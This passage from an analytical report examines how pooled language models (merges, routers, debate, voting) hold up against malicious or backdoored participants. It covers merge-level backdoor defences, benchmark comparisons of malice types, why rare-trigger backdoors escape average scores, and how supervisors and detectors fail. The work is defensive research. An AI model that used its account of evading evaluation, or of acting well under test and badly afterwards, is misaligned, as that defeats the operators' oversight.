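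Roy and colleagues describe SafeMERGE, a method that compares the specialist's changes with those of a safety-trained model, layer by layer, and corrects only the layers where the two point in clearly different directions. They report that it reduced harmful output in Llama-2 and Qwen models with almost no loss of usefulness. They object that rules for single layers can't guarantee the safety of the whole model.

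Their own method, AlignMerge, makes safety a constraint on the merge. It starts from a safety-trained base model and looks for the change in weights that minimises a total of three penalties:

L = L_geo + λ₁L_align + λ₂L_bud

- L_geo grows as the merged model moves away from the specialists, so it preserves their skills. It counts a change more heavily if the model's output is sensitive to the weight in question.
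- L_align grows as the merged model moves away from the base in directions that matter for safety.
- L_bud applies only if a measure of safety falls below a minimum that the operator has chosen.

Suppose the specialists would move two weights by 1 each, and only the first matters for safety. If the penalty on that weight has strength β, the method chooses the change x that minimises

(x − 1)² + βx²

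The first weight moves by x = 1/(1 + β), which is only 0.25 when β = 3, while the second still moves by 1. The method loses some of the specialists' skill wherever skill and safety depend on the same weights.

The last penalty is the square of the number of points by which the merged model's safety score falls below a minimum. If the base model scores 80 and the operator wants to keep at least 90% of that, the minimum is 72. A merged model that scores 70 gets a penalty of 4, and one that scores 66 gets a penalty of 36.

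The operator needs a trustworthy base model and a collection of safe and unsafe prompts to find the directions that matter for safety. The safety score, computed from the same kind of prompts, measures how clearly the model separates safe prompts from unsafe ones in its internal calculations, before it writes anything.

Roy and colleagues tested AlignMerge on five families of models. They report that it produced safer models than four other merging methods, with skills that matched or exceeded those of the best specialist. Part of that evidence is circular, because AlignMerge directly optimises the safety score they use to judge it. Lower toxicity and better ratings from a judge model are stronger evidence. AlignMerge would probably not stop a backdoor, because the prompts it relies on would not contain the trigger.

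### Removing a backdoor from a merge

Yuan and colleagues tried three general defences on their merged language models, with these results:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74–85% |
| Another model rewords each input | 38–45% | 74–83% |
| A reference model checks the output, fixed-word backdoor | 0% | 57–65% |
| Further training and removal of some weights | 100% | 72–85% |

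Rewording the input sometimes removes the trigger, but requires a call to a second model each time. The output check, CleanGen, compares what the merged model writes with what a trusted reference model would have written, and replaces suspicious words. It completely stopped the backdoor that outputs a fixed, irrelevant word, but made the merged model much worse at its ordinary work. When the backdoor gave a wrong label instead, the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time, probably because a wrong label looks like a normal answer. Further training on 100 clean examples from each task had no effect on the attack.

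More specialised defences change the merge itself, but they were built around image models. Yang and colleagues' Defense-Aware Merging uses two masks to decide which weights to reset to their values in the base model. One covers weights where the members' tasks interfere with one another. The other covers weights that react most strongly to small input disturbances created to change the model's answers. These weights are suspect because, in a backdoored model, such disturbances tend to have effects similar to those of the real trigger.

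The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or which member is bad, but does need unlabelled test images for every task and enough computing power to adjust the masks repeatedly. Some suspect weights also store useful skills, which the merge then loses. Yang and colleagues report that the method lowered attack success rates by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%. If the attack success rate started above 70%, the merged model would still misclassify most triggered images.

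Pawlak and colleagues defend a merged model by subtracting the weight changes made by a known backdoor. The defender plants a simple backdoor, triggered by a white square, in a model of their own and subtracts the weights of a clean model trained on the same task. The difference represents the backdoor alone, and the defender subtracts it from the merged model. The defence relies on the group's finding that backdoors which survive merging change the weights in similar ways, so removing a known one weakens an unknown one. The defender can use any dataset and needs no information about the attack. But the defence would not work against a backdoor that changes different weights.

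Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, object that the weights which store a backdoor also store useful skills, so subtraction damages both. Their method works with a model's features, the lists of numbers that it calculates from an input at each layer. They train an additional model to give the right answer even when its features contain a disturbance that resembles a backdoor's effect. Its task vector, τ_repair, then goes into the merge:

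θ_new = θ_base + (1 − α)τ_merged + ατ_repair

With α = 0.3, the merged model keeps 70% of its original change, including the backdoor, and the repair vector makes up the rest. This scaling weakens the original skills by the same proportion, so the repair model must learn to preserve them.

The method assumes that averaging the weights of two related models also roughly averages their features. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on the error in this assumption:

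error ≤ ½α(1 − α) × C × d²

Here d is the distance between the two models' weights, and C measures how sharply the features can curve along the path between them. At α = 0.5 the limit is (C/8)d², which has the same form as the limit on the loss from averaging two models. At α = 0.1 it is about a third as large. The assumption is therefore safest when the models are close together and one dominates the mixture, but a small α also leaves more of the backdoor in place.

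Zhu and colleagues report that their defence consistently suppressed backdoors, whether fine-tuning had changed all the weights or only added a small set of new ones. However, the defender needs a separate set of clean images and must fine-tune another model, so merging loses one of its main advantages, which is that it needs no data or training.

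## The pooling methods tested side by side

Experiments on debate, routing and merging have mostly used different models, tasks and attacks, so they can't show which method best withstands a bad participant. Yang and colleagues tested eight pooling methods on the same ten datasets, adding the same kinds of malicious model to each method.

### Five specialists and a malicious newcomer

The pool began with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, each fine-tuned on different data, such as mathematics or Python code. The researchers ran every method with these five models, then added a malicious one and ran it again. They made the malicious models from the same Qwen model in four ways:

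- Prompting gives the model hidden instructions to be deceitful and to answer wrongly from time to time.
- Activation steering adds fixed numbers to the model's internal calculations while it runs, which push it towards making things up.
- Fine-tuning trains it on wrong or unsafe answers, with a separate model for each subject.
- Reversed-reward training gives it high rewards for bad answers and low ones for good answers.

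Two of the methods route questions to whole models. The LLM router is a language model trained to pick a participant, and the graph router is GraphRouter. In two others, debate and feedback, the models exchange text. In feedback, they revise their answers after reading one another's criticisms. In Feng and colleagues' MoCo software, both methods end with a model summarising the answers instead of a vote. The other four methods are logit averaging, logit contrasting (which pushes the best model's logits away from the worst one's), greedy soup and DARE-TIES.

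The datasets came in pairs. CocoNot contains requests a model should decline, and SafetyBench has multiple-choice questions about safety. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and NLGraph tests reasoning about networks of linked points. MMLU-redux and TruthfulQA cover knowledge, HumanEval and DS-1000 cover coding, and IFBench and IFEval check whether a model follows instructions exactly.

The four malicious models differed greatly in accuracy when tested alone. Averaged over the ten datasets, the untampered Qwen model scored 57.5%, the prompted one 55.0%, the fine-tuned one 45.0%, the reversed-reward one 28.7% and the steered one 4.5%. The prompted model beat the untampered one on five datasets. The steered model scored 2.7% on MMLU-redux, where guessing would score about 25%, so it was probably writing unusable text more often than plausible wrong answers.

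### How much each method lost

The table gives each method's worst average loss, as a percentage of its score without the malicious model. The last column is this report's calculation from the paper's results for each dataset, weighting all ten datasets equally.

| Method | Most damaging malice | Loss stated by Yang and colleagues | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph router | Steering | 34.99% | 33.1% |
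| LLM router | Steering | 21.72% | 18.7% |
| DARE-TIES | Reversed reward | 8.10% | 4.7% |
| Feedback | Fine-tuning | 7.08% | 7.1% |
| Debate | Fine-tuning | 4.79% | 6.2% |
| Logit contrasting | Reversed reward | – | 7.4% |
| Logit averaging | – | None | None |
| Greedy soup | – | None | None |

The two columns differ because the paper's figures give more weight to datasets with more questions, although it calls them macro-averages, which normally weight datasets equally. Weighting each dataset by its number of test questions reproduces the stated losses for both routers, debate and feedback to two decimal places. It gives 7.0% for DARE-TIES instead of the stated 8.10%, and 6.8% for logit contrasting, for which the paper gives no figure. The weighting favours debate because its 13-point loss on HumanEval comes from only 140 questions, while five of the other datasets have 1,000 each.

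The paper's introduction presents 34.9% as an average worst-case loss, but it is the graph router's loss alone. According to its abstract, malicious models lowered performance by 7.12% in reasoning and 7.94% in safety, and the abstract of Yang and colleagues' conference version, published in July 2026, repeats both numbers. The safety figure combines an average fall of 22.05% on CocoNot, which tests whether models decline bad requests, with a rise of about 6.2% on SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about safety.

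### Which methods dilute the harm

To compare these losses with a participant's proportional share, we need to know how far each malicious model falls below its peers. The next table uses the untampered Qwen model as a stand-in for the five specialists, but only a rough one, because some were much better at their own subjects. The changes are in percentage points, averaged equally over the ten datasets.

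| Method | Sound pool | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning | Reversed reward | Effect on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM router | 60.7% | +0.1 | −11.4 | −5.3 | −8.5 | Amplifies |
| Graph router | 54.5% | −1.8 | −18.1 | −7.8 | −6.6 | Amplifies |
| Debate | 57.8% | −1.5 | −1.8 | −3.6 | −1.1 | Mostly dilutes |
| Feedback | 46.3% | −0.7 | −1.5 | −3.3 | +5.2 | Mostly dilutes |
| Logit averaging | 48.7% | – | – | +1.4 | +1.3 | No harm |
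| Logit contrasting | 43.8% | – | – | −1.6 | −3.2 | Inherits or dilutes |
| Greedy soup | 54.7% | – | – | 0.0 | +0.8 | No harm |
| DARE-TIES | 61.1% | – | – | −1.4 | −2.9 | Inherits or dilutes |
| Proportional share | | −0.4 | −8.8 | −2.1 | −4.8 | |

The routers lost more than the proportional share from all three of the more harmful models. Debate and feedback lost far less than that share from the steered and reversed-reward models, and slightly more from the fine-tuned one. The slight excess is weak evidence of amplification, because the random choice of questions could move a ten-dataset average by about a point. The prompted model did so little harm alone that its column is of little use for comparing the methods.

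A small average loss can hide a large one on a single dataset. With the reversed-reward model, DARE-TIES fell from 51.8% to 14.5% on NLGraph, below the 28.8% that the malicious model, its worst member, scored alone. The merged model's average on the other nine datasets rose by almost a point. With the fine-tuned model, DARE-TIES fell from 57.4% to 31.2% on IFEval, nearly down to the malicious model's own 27.4%, while its scores on both reasoning tests rose by about 9 points. DARE-TIES severely amplified the harm on NLGraph and IFEval, but an operator who looked only at the averages would conclude that it dilutes the harm.

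A similar case occurred with logit contrasting, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.5% to 22.0% with the reversed-reward model in the pool. That model looked normal on GSM8K, scoring 34.8% alone, slightly more than the untampered Qwen model. It may have ranked best or worst on the practice questions, and either rank would have let it change the logits for every token.

### The routers' choices

The graph router's largest losses were on CocoNot, where its score fell from 61.3% to between 16.8% and 18.4% with the three stronger kinds of malice. Alone, these malicious models scored between 0.3% and 6.0%. If the sound models stayed as accurate as before on the questions they still received, the router must have sent about three-quarters of the requests to the malicious model. On GSM8K with the steered model, the router's score fell from 73.8% to 26.0%, so by the same reasoning it sent that model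 about 65% of the problems.

That is a strange choice, because the steered model got every GSM8K problem wrong. The fine-tuned model got 30% of them right, and including it in the pool didn't reduce the router's performance. Steering acts only while a model is running, so the router may have learned from results the model produced before it was steered. A participant that behaved well during the router's training and badly afterwards would produce the same pattern. But the timing of the steering can't explain the CocoNot results, where the router did just as badly with models whose weights had changed permanently.

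This router also seems to have been unreliable even when all its models were sound. Its sound pool scored 51.5% on SafetyBench, far below the 74.9% of a single untampered Qwen model. Adding the reversed-reward model raised the pool to 77.7%, although that model scored only 37.7% alone. That model's answers couldn't have caused the improvement, so the router must have changed which of the sound models it chose. That change could just as easily have lowered the score, so some of the damage in other tests may come from retraining the router with six models instead of five.

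### Scores that rose

The main results contain 240 comparisons between a sound pool and the same pool with a malicious model. Scores fell in 125, rose in 97 and stayed the same in 18. A useless participant could occasionally raise a score by chance, but some of the gains were large. Feedback gained 25.8 points on IFEval with the prompted model, and logit contrasting gained 25.9 on SafetyBench with the reversed-reward model.

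A limit of 256 tokens on each response may have contributed. The untampered Qwen model scored 33.1% on GSM8K. In Feng and colleagues' MoCo tests, which allowed 512 tokens, the best of three general models of about the same size averaged 83.4% on GSM8K and a harder mathematics test. The shorter limit probably cut off many solutions before they reached an answer, in which case anything that shortened the responses could raise the score, even without improving the reasoning.

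The experiment also lacks a comparison in which the sixth participant is sound, so we can't separate the effect of malice from the effect of changing the pool. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *You're Hired* how much changing the pool can affect results among ordinary models. They drew teams of four at random from ten fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models and tested the teams with four pooling methods. On GSM8K, random teams scored 50.5% (±10.0 points) with routing and 45.2% (±13.4 points) with DARE-TIES. Merging the four models with the best individual scores gave 31.4%, less than half the best single model's 65.6%. None of these models was deliberately malicious, so a merge can collapse on one task for other reasons, which may partly explain DARE-TIES's fall on NLGraph.

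### More bad participants, and other pools

Yang and colleagues varied the number of malicious models in tests of the graph router and debate on CocoNot, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Adding more generally did more damage, and with five in the pool, performance fell by 88.0% on CocoNot, 58.9% on GSM8K and 51.5% on TruthfulQA. Once a router prefers one malicious model, others can do little further damage. A single steered model had already cut the graph router's CocoNot score by 73%.

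Groups of similar malicious models did more harm than equally large groups of different ones. This fits what happens in a vote, where shared mistakes do more harm than scattered ones, though Yang and colleagues call it counterintuitive. The explanation suits debate better than routing, where the models never see one another's answers. A simpler explanation may be that varied groups include weak members. Replacing a steered model with a prompted one, for example, makes a group more varied and much less harmful.

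The researchers also tested whether training a model to behave maliciously in one subject affects others. Betley and colleagues (2025) had found that training a single model to misbehave in one narrow area can make it misbehave generally, which they called emergent misalignment. In the pools, models fine-tuned on bad answers in one subject also lowered performance in others, but usually by less than in their own. An operator who tests a suspect model only on its advertised subject could therefore miss some of the harm, though probably not the worst of it.

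Mixing model families gave no consistent protection. In one test, the five sound models were Qwen, Llama, Olmo, Tulu and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K.

| Sixth participant | Graph router | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 73.7% |
| Prompted | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Steered | 43.0% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 43.1% | 77.9% |
| Reversed reward | 42.7% | 78.9% |

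Accuracy fell in five of the eight cases. The steered model lowered debate's accuracy by 19.6 points here, more than its proportional share of about 12, but in the pool of Qwen models it had not lowered debate's accuracy at all on the same test. The router's gain of 22 points with the prompted model is probably another effect of retraining, since that model scored 11% alone.

The results for steering also depend on its strength. Yang and colleagues report that the damage on CocoNot grew as they steered harder, but their figures show no steady trend. The labels for the two methods seem to be swapped, because at the strongest setting each method has the score that the other has in the main results. If they are swapped, the graph router scored between 36% and 49% at the eight weaker settings and 16.8% only at the strongest, which the main experiment used. A slightly weaker attack would then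 have made routing look considerably safer.

### Is deeper pooling more robust?

Yang and colleagues conclude that "deeper" pooling, which combines logits or weights, resists malicious models better than routing or exchanging text. Their averages support this for logit averaging and greedy soup, but the comparison isn't even. Only the routers and text methods faced steering, the most harmful kind of malice. If we count only fine-tuning and reversed rewards, which all eight methods faced, the worst losses are these:

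| Method | Worst loss (points) | Score after that loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLM router | 8.5 | 52.2% |
| Graph router | 7.8 | 46.6% |
| Debate | 3.6 | 54.2% |
| Feedback | 3.3 | 43.0% |
| Logit contrasting | 3.2 | 40.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 2.9 | 58.2% |
| Greedy soup | 0.0 | 54.7% |
| Logit averaging | None | 50.0% |

The routers still do worst. But debate and feedback (which exchange text), logit contrasting (which combines logits) and DARE-TIES (which combines weights) now score within a point of one another, so the depth at which the models interact doesn't separate these four methods.

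With a malicious participant present, the methods rank differently by score than by points lost. DARE-TIES lost almost 3 points but still had the highest score, while logit averaging lost nothing and scored 50.0%. DARE-TIES was also the only method that still beat a single untampered Qwen model, which scored 57.5%.

Greedy soup's result comes from its filter, which used practice questions from the same datasets as the test. Half of its 20 scores were identical with and without the malicious model, and most of the others changed by less than 2 points. This shows that testing candidates keeps out visibly bad ones. It is little evidence of whether a merged model still performs well with a malicious model in it, since the filter presumably kept most of the malicious models out. The filter had few practice questions for some datasets, with only 24 for HumanEval and 41 for IFEval.

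Logit averaging had no such filter, and Yang and colleagues attribute its robustness to the small weight that each model receives. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) defines the method as an average of probabilities, in which a small weight caps a model's influence. A small weight would not cap a model's influence on an average of logits, because extreme scores can dominate that average. The malicious models in this experiment had apparently learned to prefer bad answers without producing such scores, but another model might produce them.

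Logit averaging also scored so low on some tests that a malicious model could not lower its score much. Without one, it scored 28.2% on MMLU-redux, close to guessing, and 18.6% on DS-1000, where the routing, text and merging methods all scored above 60%. Logit contrasting scored zero on DS-1000 even without a malicious model.

The weights may explain why logit averaging improved. Yang and colleagues state that every model had a weight of 1/3. If they applied that to the whole pool, the weights added up to 5/3 with five models and 2 with six. A larger total makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. Adding the sixth model would then have had the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature by a sixth, on top of whatever the model itself contributed.

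### Why a backdoor would not show up

The malicious models in this comparison gave bad answers to ordinary questions, which is the kind of harm that average scores measure best. None of them had a triggered backdoor.

Suppose a pool answers a share a of ordinary questions correctly. Its members include a backdoored model, the trigger appears in a share t of the questions, and the planted behaviour then replaces the right answer with probability s. The accuracy lost on average is

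t × s × a

With a = 0.6, a backdoor that always works (s = 1) and a trigger in one in 10,000 questions, the loss is 0.006 percentage points. The ten datasets have 7,307 test questions in total, so a trigger that rare has about a 48% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, the measured loss is zero whatever the value of s.

A merged model can therefore show little average damage and still contain a working backdoor, as the Merge Hijacking attack showed in language models. *RogueMerge* (2026), a study of similar attacks, reports that merged models with its planted behaviour did about as well as clean merges on ordinary tasks, or better. So merging may look safest when methods are compared by average score, yet still be a poor choice for an operator who fears a hostile contributor.

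### Voting and debate with larger models

Nearly all the models in Yang and colleagues' tests had 7 or 8 billion weights, and no equally broad comparison covers routers, soups and merges on larger models. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) comes closest for methods that exchange text or answers. It tested five models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-30B, on six sets of mathematics and logic problems, with five copies of one model in each pool. One to four of the copies received a private message that confidently recommended the same wrong answer.

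The results below are for a plain vote, averaged over all five models and six tests. The proportional share is one fifth of the difference between the results of a pool with no corrupted participants and a pool with only corrupted ones, multiplied by the number of corrupted participants.

| Corrupted participants | Accuracy of the vote | Loss (points) | Proportional share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
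| 0 | 89.4% | – | – |
| 1 | 90.8% | None | 11.5 |
| 2 | 86.1% | 3.3 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 46.2% | 43.2 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 32.1% | 57.3 | 57.3 |

Voting removed almost all of the harm while the corrupted participants were a minority, but amplified it once they had a majority. This fits the earlier calculation that accurate honest members rarely tie, so one bad vote rarely decides the result. The models also differed in how readily they followed instructions. With three corrupted copies, Llama-3.3-70B's vote averaged 15%, while Qwen3-30B's still averaged 80%.

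Two rounds of debate scored 5.2 points below a plain vote when a minority of participants was corrupted, and 4.0 points above it when a majority was. The first result agrees with the experiments in which discussion let a dishonest participant influence the others' votes. The second shows that discussion can help when corrupted participants have enough votes to win.

*The Consensus Trap* proposes a different way to exchange text, in which participants take turns adding to one unfinished answer, at most 100 tokens each turn. The pool writes five answers this way and votes on them. This did about as well as voting on separately written answers when a minority of participants were corrupted, and 25.1 points better on average when a majority were. On one logic test with three corrupted copies, it raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 0.8% to 89.1%.

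An honest minority can win this way if its corrections outweigh the majority's interference. In a small test on 32 mathematics questions, an independent reading of the unfinished answer after each turn measured how strongly it favoured the right option over the planted one. An honest turn raised this measure (the log-odds) by 0.352 on average, and a corrupted turn lowered it by only 0.047. Two honest turns and three corrupted ones therefore gave a net gain of

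2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.56

The corrupted copies seem to have mostly continued the reasoning already written. A model trained to sabotage its peers might depart from it, and each of its turns could then do far more damage.

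## Finding, excluding and outvoting the untrustworthy participant

An operator who suspects that a pool has a bad participant can try to find and remove it, which requires some way to tell good participants from bad ones. The operator can instead combine the answers in a way that limits any one participant's influence, without identifying the bad one. This requires enough honest participants, and they must behave fairly predictably.

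### Removing a suspect

Yang and colleagues tested removal on the two routers, debate and feedback. Each pool had five sound models and one malicious one, either the steered model or the one trained with reversed rewards. In one set of tests the pool had to protect itself:

- In debate and feedback, the participants vote on which of them look suspicious before the discussion starts, and the software leaves those out.
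- The LLM router names its two best choices, and the software picks one of them at random.
- The graph router passes the question to its second choice if it isn't confident enough in its first.

The router versions don't identify anyone. They only make it less likely that a bad model at the top of the ranking will answer.

In the other tests, a supervisor outside the pool scored every participant's first answer, and the software disabled the lowest scorers before the pool started work. The supervisor was either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, acting as a judge, or a reward model, which is trained to rate the quality of each answer with a number.

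The table averages the published scores over five datasets and both malicious models.

| Method | Sound pool | Malicious model, no defence | Pool protects itself | Judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM router | 56.5% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 57.1% | 55.0% |
| Graph router | 54.4% | 34.9% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 54.7% |
| Debate | 50.9% | 48.9% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Feedback | 45.2% | 42.7% | 49.9% | 51.3% | 49.6% |

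Having the LLM router pick at random between two candidate models barely helped. If one of the two is malicious, it still gets half of those questions, and if neither is, the router passes up its better choice half the time.

Most of the supervised pools scored higher than the sound pool had without a supervisor. Dropping the weakest answers would probably also help a pool with no malicious member. The published results don't include a supervised sound pool, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing malicious answers.

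### What the recovery figures measure

Yang and colleagues measure recovery by dividing a pool's score after the defence by the sound pool's score. On CocoNot, which tests whether models decline bad requests, the reversed-reward model lowered the LLM router's score from 56.8% to 36.8%, and the reward model raised it to 54.1%. That counts as a 95.2% recovery (54.1 divided by 56.8), but the router regained only 17.3 of the 20 points it had lost, or 86.5%. By the same measure, the router would have shown a 64.8% recovery with no defence.

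The paper gives two averages for the share of initial performance that external supervisors recovered, 95.3% in the abstract and 96.8% in the introduction. In the results section, supervisors did 4.5 points better than the pools that protected themselves, which puts those pools at 92.3%. Averaging the two supervised defences and the unsupervised one (96.8, 96.8 and 92.3) gives 95.3, so the abstract's figure appears to cover all three defences and the introduction's only the two with a supervisor.

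The published scores support this reading. If any score above the original counts as a full recovery, pools with a supervisor average 96.9% of their original score, pools that protect themselves average 93.1%, and the average for all three defences is 95.7%. Undefended pools average 83.6%. Pools with a supervisor therefore recovered about four-fifths of the loss, and pools that protect themselves nearly three-fifths.

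Recovery was worst on CocoNot, at 89.2% on average and about 75% in the worst case. The graph router scored 61.3% on CocoNot with sound models, but at most 49.5% with any of the defences. In feedback with the reversed-reward model, all three defences slightly lowered the CocoNot score. A supervisor that favours helpful answers may score refusals low, and so disable the models that were right to refuse.

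### Keeping credit scores during a debate

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, trained a detector to score the messages in a debate. It is a small Qwen model with 3 billion weights, and it learned from more than 100,000 pairs of messages from simulated attacks. One message in each pair is sound and the other is wrong or misleading. Training lowers

loss = −log σ(s_good − s_bad)

where s is a message's score and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.13 if the sound message scores 2 points higher than the bad one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Another term is meant to tie the scores to a reference answer. As published, it rewards the detector for scoring the sound message above the reference, so it is unclear how this would keep the scores factual.

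During a debate, each protected participant runs its own copy of the detector. Every round, the detector scores everyone's messages and blacklists the k participants with the lowest scores, and the protected participant ignores them for the rest of the debate. Because someone always scores lowest, this rule excludes honest participants even when everyone is honest.

Feng and Pan tested groups of five honest and three malicious participants on six datasets against six attacks, three of which were absent from the training data. They claim in the abstract that detection was close to 100% within two rounds, but in the results section they report an accuracy of 85.9% to 92.1%, depending on the dataset. The detector wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest participants and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones. In a group of this size, it would exclude about one honest participant every two debates and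 miss about one malicious participant every three. Two earlier detectors had accuracies of 68% to 79%.

Groups scored 97% to 98% when nobody attacked them. After three rounds with the detector, they scored 90% to 94% against the weaker attacks and 83% to 88% against the stronger ones. Against AutoInject, one of the stronger attacks, accuracy rose from 74% in the first round to 86% in the third, which closed about half of the gap with groups that weren't attacked.

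The false alarms would matter more if malicious participants were rare. Suppose one participant in 100 is malicious, and a detector catches 88% of malicious participants but wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. It would flag about 11 of every 100 participants, and on average fewer than one of those 11 would be malicious.

### How a supervisor can fail

A supervisor can remove any participant, so a compromised supervisor could remove the honest models and leave the untrustworthy one to answer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, try to avoid depending on one judge by having several evaluators score each answer. They combine the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A minority of extreme scores can't move this point very far. The operator then has to trust that most of the evaluators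 are honest. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that the method is fragile when the evaluators' scores vary widely.

Honest supervisors also make mistakes, and may make the same ones as the participants. Yang and colleagues made all the participants, both sound and malicious, from the same model they used as the judge. If that family of models tends to accept a wrong answer, the judge probably will too.

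The reward model had an unusual advantage as supervisor against one of the malicious models. Yang and colleagues had trained that participant on the reward model's own scores, reversed, so it had learned to write answers that the reward model would rate badly. A real attacker would have no reason to do this. Even so, the judge did slightly better than the reward model against that participant (54.1% against 52.7%, averaged over the four methods).

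The malicious models in these tests were also easy to spot. On its own, the steered model scored 4.5% across the ten datasets. Both malicious models scored zero on HumanEval, a coding test. The LLM router with the judge scored 84.3% on that test whichever of the two was in the pool, which suggests that the judge removed the malicious model each time. Yang and colleagues did not test removal against their fine-tuned model, which gave more plausible answers and did the most damage to debate and feedback. A supervisor would probably find that model harder to detect.

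A supervisor that judges participants by a sample of their past answers relies on them to keep behaving the same way. Like a benchmark, such a sample will usually miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Scoring every answer separately avoids this problem if the supervisor can recognise the planted answer as bad.

SentinelNet starts each debate with an empty blacklist, so a participant can't build up trust on easy questions and exploit it later. Feng and Pan argue that the detector would also catch participants that imitate good answers, distort a discussion gradually or work together, but they did not test it against any of these.

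### The dissenter who is right

SentinelNet's training labels depend on whether an answer is correct, so it learns to detect errors, whatever their cause. A vote among the participants can't reliably detect even errors, because it may only identify whoever disagrees with the rest.

If each of five honest participants has an independent 10% chance of answering a hard question correctly, exactly one of them will be right on 33% of such questions. If the other four have settled on the same tempting wrong answer and vote to exclude the fifth, they remove the only right answer before anyone has discussed it. A plain vote on the answers would also go wrong here, but a debate would give the dissenter a chance to persuade the others.

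An outside supervisor can protect such a dissenter if it judges the reasoning and ignores how many participants agree. An operator can also keep the suspect's text and attach a warning, but Wolf and colleagues found that this corrected far fewer errors than deleting the text. To limit the harm from a mistake, the operator can exclude a participant for one question and restore it for the next.

### What a good supervisor leaves for the pool to add

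A supervisor that could solve every problem would make the pool unnecessary. Yang and colleagues also tested their supervisor, an ordinary model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its own, which allows a rough comparison. On the five datasets used for the defences, it scored 52.7% alone, while the pools it supervised scored between 51.3% (feedback) and 57.1% (the LLM router).

Most of that advantage comes from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where the limit on response length probably lowered the supervisor's own score. On the other four datasets, the supervisor scored 57.6% alone and the four pools it supervised scored 45.9% to 56.2%, so an operator would have done better to let the supervisor answer.

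The pool is more useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A program that runs a set of tests can reject faulty code without being able to write any. In the study of Colombian law, a supervisor that could always recognise the right answer among those of all fifteen models would have beaten the best single model by nearly 8 points. But every participant must answer before the supervisor can compare the answers. This removes much of the benefit of a router, whose main purpose is to save money by running one model per question.

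### Reaching agreement when one participant lies

Researchers in distributed computing have long designed systems that tolerate bad participants without identifying them. They call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

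Without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to reach agreement when f of them are Byzantine. It therefore needs four participants to tolerate one Byzantine participant and seven to tolerate two.

In the procedure with four participants, S sends its answer to A, B and C. Each of these tells the other two what it received, then takes the most common of the three reports it has received.

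- If C is the traitor and S sent "yes" to everyone, A has "yes" from S, "yes" from B and perhaps "no" from C. A chooses "yes", and so does B.
- If S is the traitor and sends "yes" to A and B but "no" to C, the other three report honestly. All three end up with two "yes" reports and one "no", and all choose "yes".

The procedure fails with only S, A and B. If S tells A "yes" while B claims that S said "no", A can't tell whether S or B is lying. If S signed its messages, A could tell, because B couldn't forge S's signature.

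The participants decide a question by repeating the exchange with each of the four as the sender. The honest ones then have identical lists of four answers, so they reach the same result if they apply the same rule, such as a majority vote.

Many pools need fewer participants than this. When one trusted program collects all the answers, no participant can send different answers to different recipients, so 2f + 1 participants are enough for the honest ones to outvote f bad ones, provided the honest ones agree. The stricter requirement applies when participants exchange messages directly.

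The procedure ensures agreement, but the agreed answer can still be wrong. If all three honest participants in a pool of four make the same mistake, they will agree on it every time. The procedure also assumes that honest participants follow a fixed rule, whereas a language model may respond to an argument, misread a message or change its position. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, stress that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists. It does not guarantee that models will agree merely because they have been told to.

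### Language models often fail to agree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 models to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The models had no reason to prefer any number. A group succeeded if two-thirds of its members voted to stop within 50 rounds and all its honest members then had the same number. That number had to be one that an honest member had started with.

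Even with no bad participants, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The 14-billion-weight version of the model succeeded 67.4% of the time, and the 8-billion-weight version only 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four (33.3% against 46.6%). Telling the larger model that there might be traitors in the group lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. A warning can therefore do harm when there are no traitors, although Amayuelas and colleagues found that warning debaters usually improved their accuracy.

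Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four bad participants to a group of eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because groups ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid result. The stopping rule made stalling easy. With four bad participants in a group of twelve, stopping took eight votes, so if the bad ones refused to stop, one hesitant honest member could keep the game going.

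Anand and Pappas tried a similar game with 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, and added a filter from the classical theory. Before a model sees the latest numbers, software sorts them and removes the f highest and the f lowest. Suppose five honest participants propose 18, 20, 21, 23 and 25, and two bad ones propose 0 and 49. With f set to 2, the filter leaves 20, 21 and 23. If f is at least the number of bad participants, any number of theirs that remains must lie between numbers from honest participants.

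An operator rarely knows how many participants are bad, so Anand and Pappas also ran a version that always removed six numbers from each end. The table gives the share of ten trials in which the honest participants agreed.

| Bad participants | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

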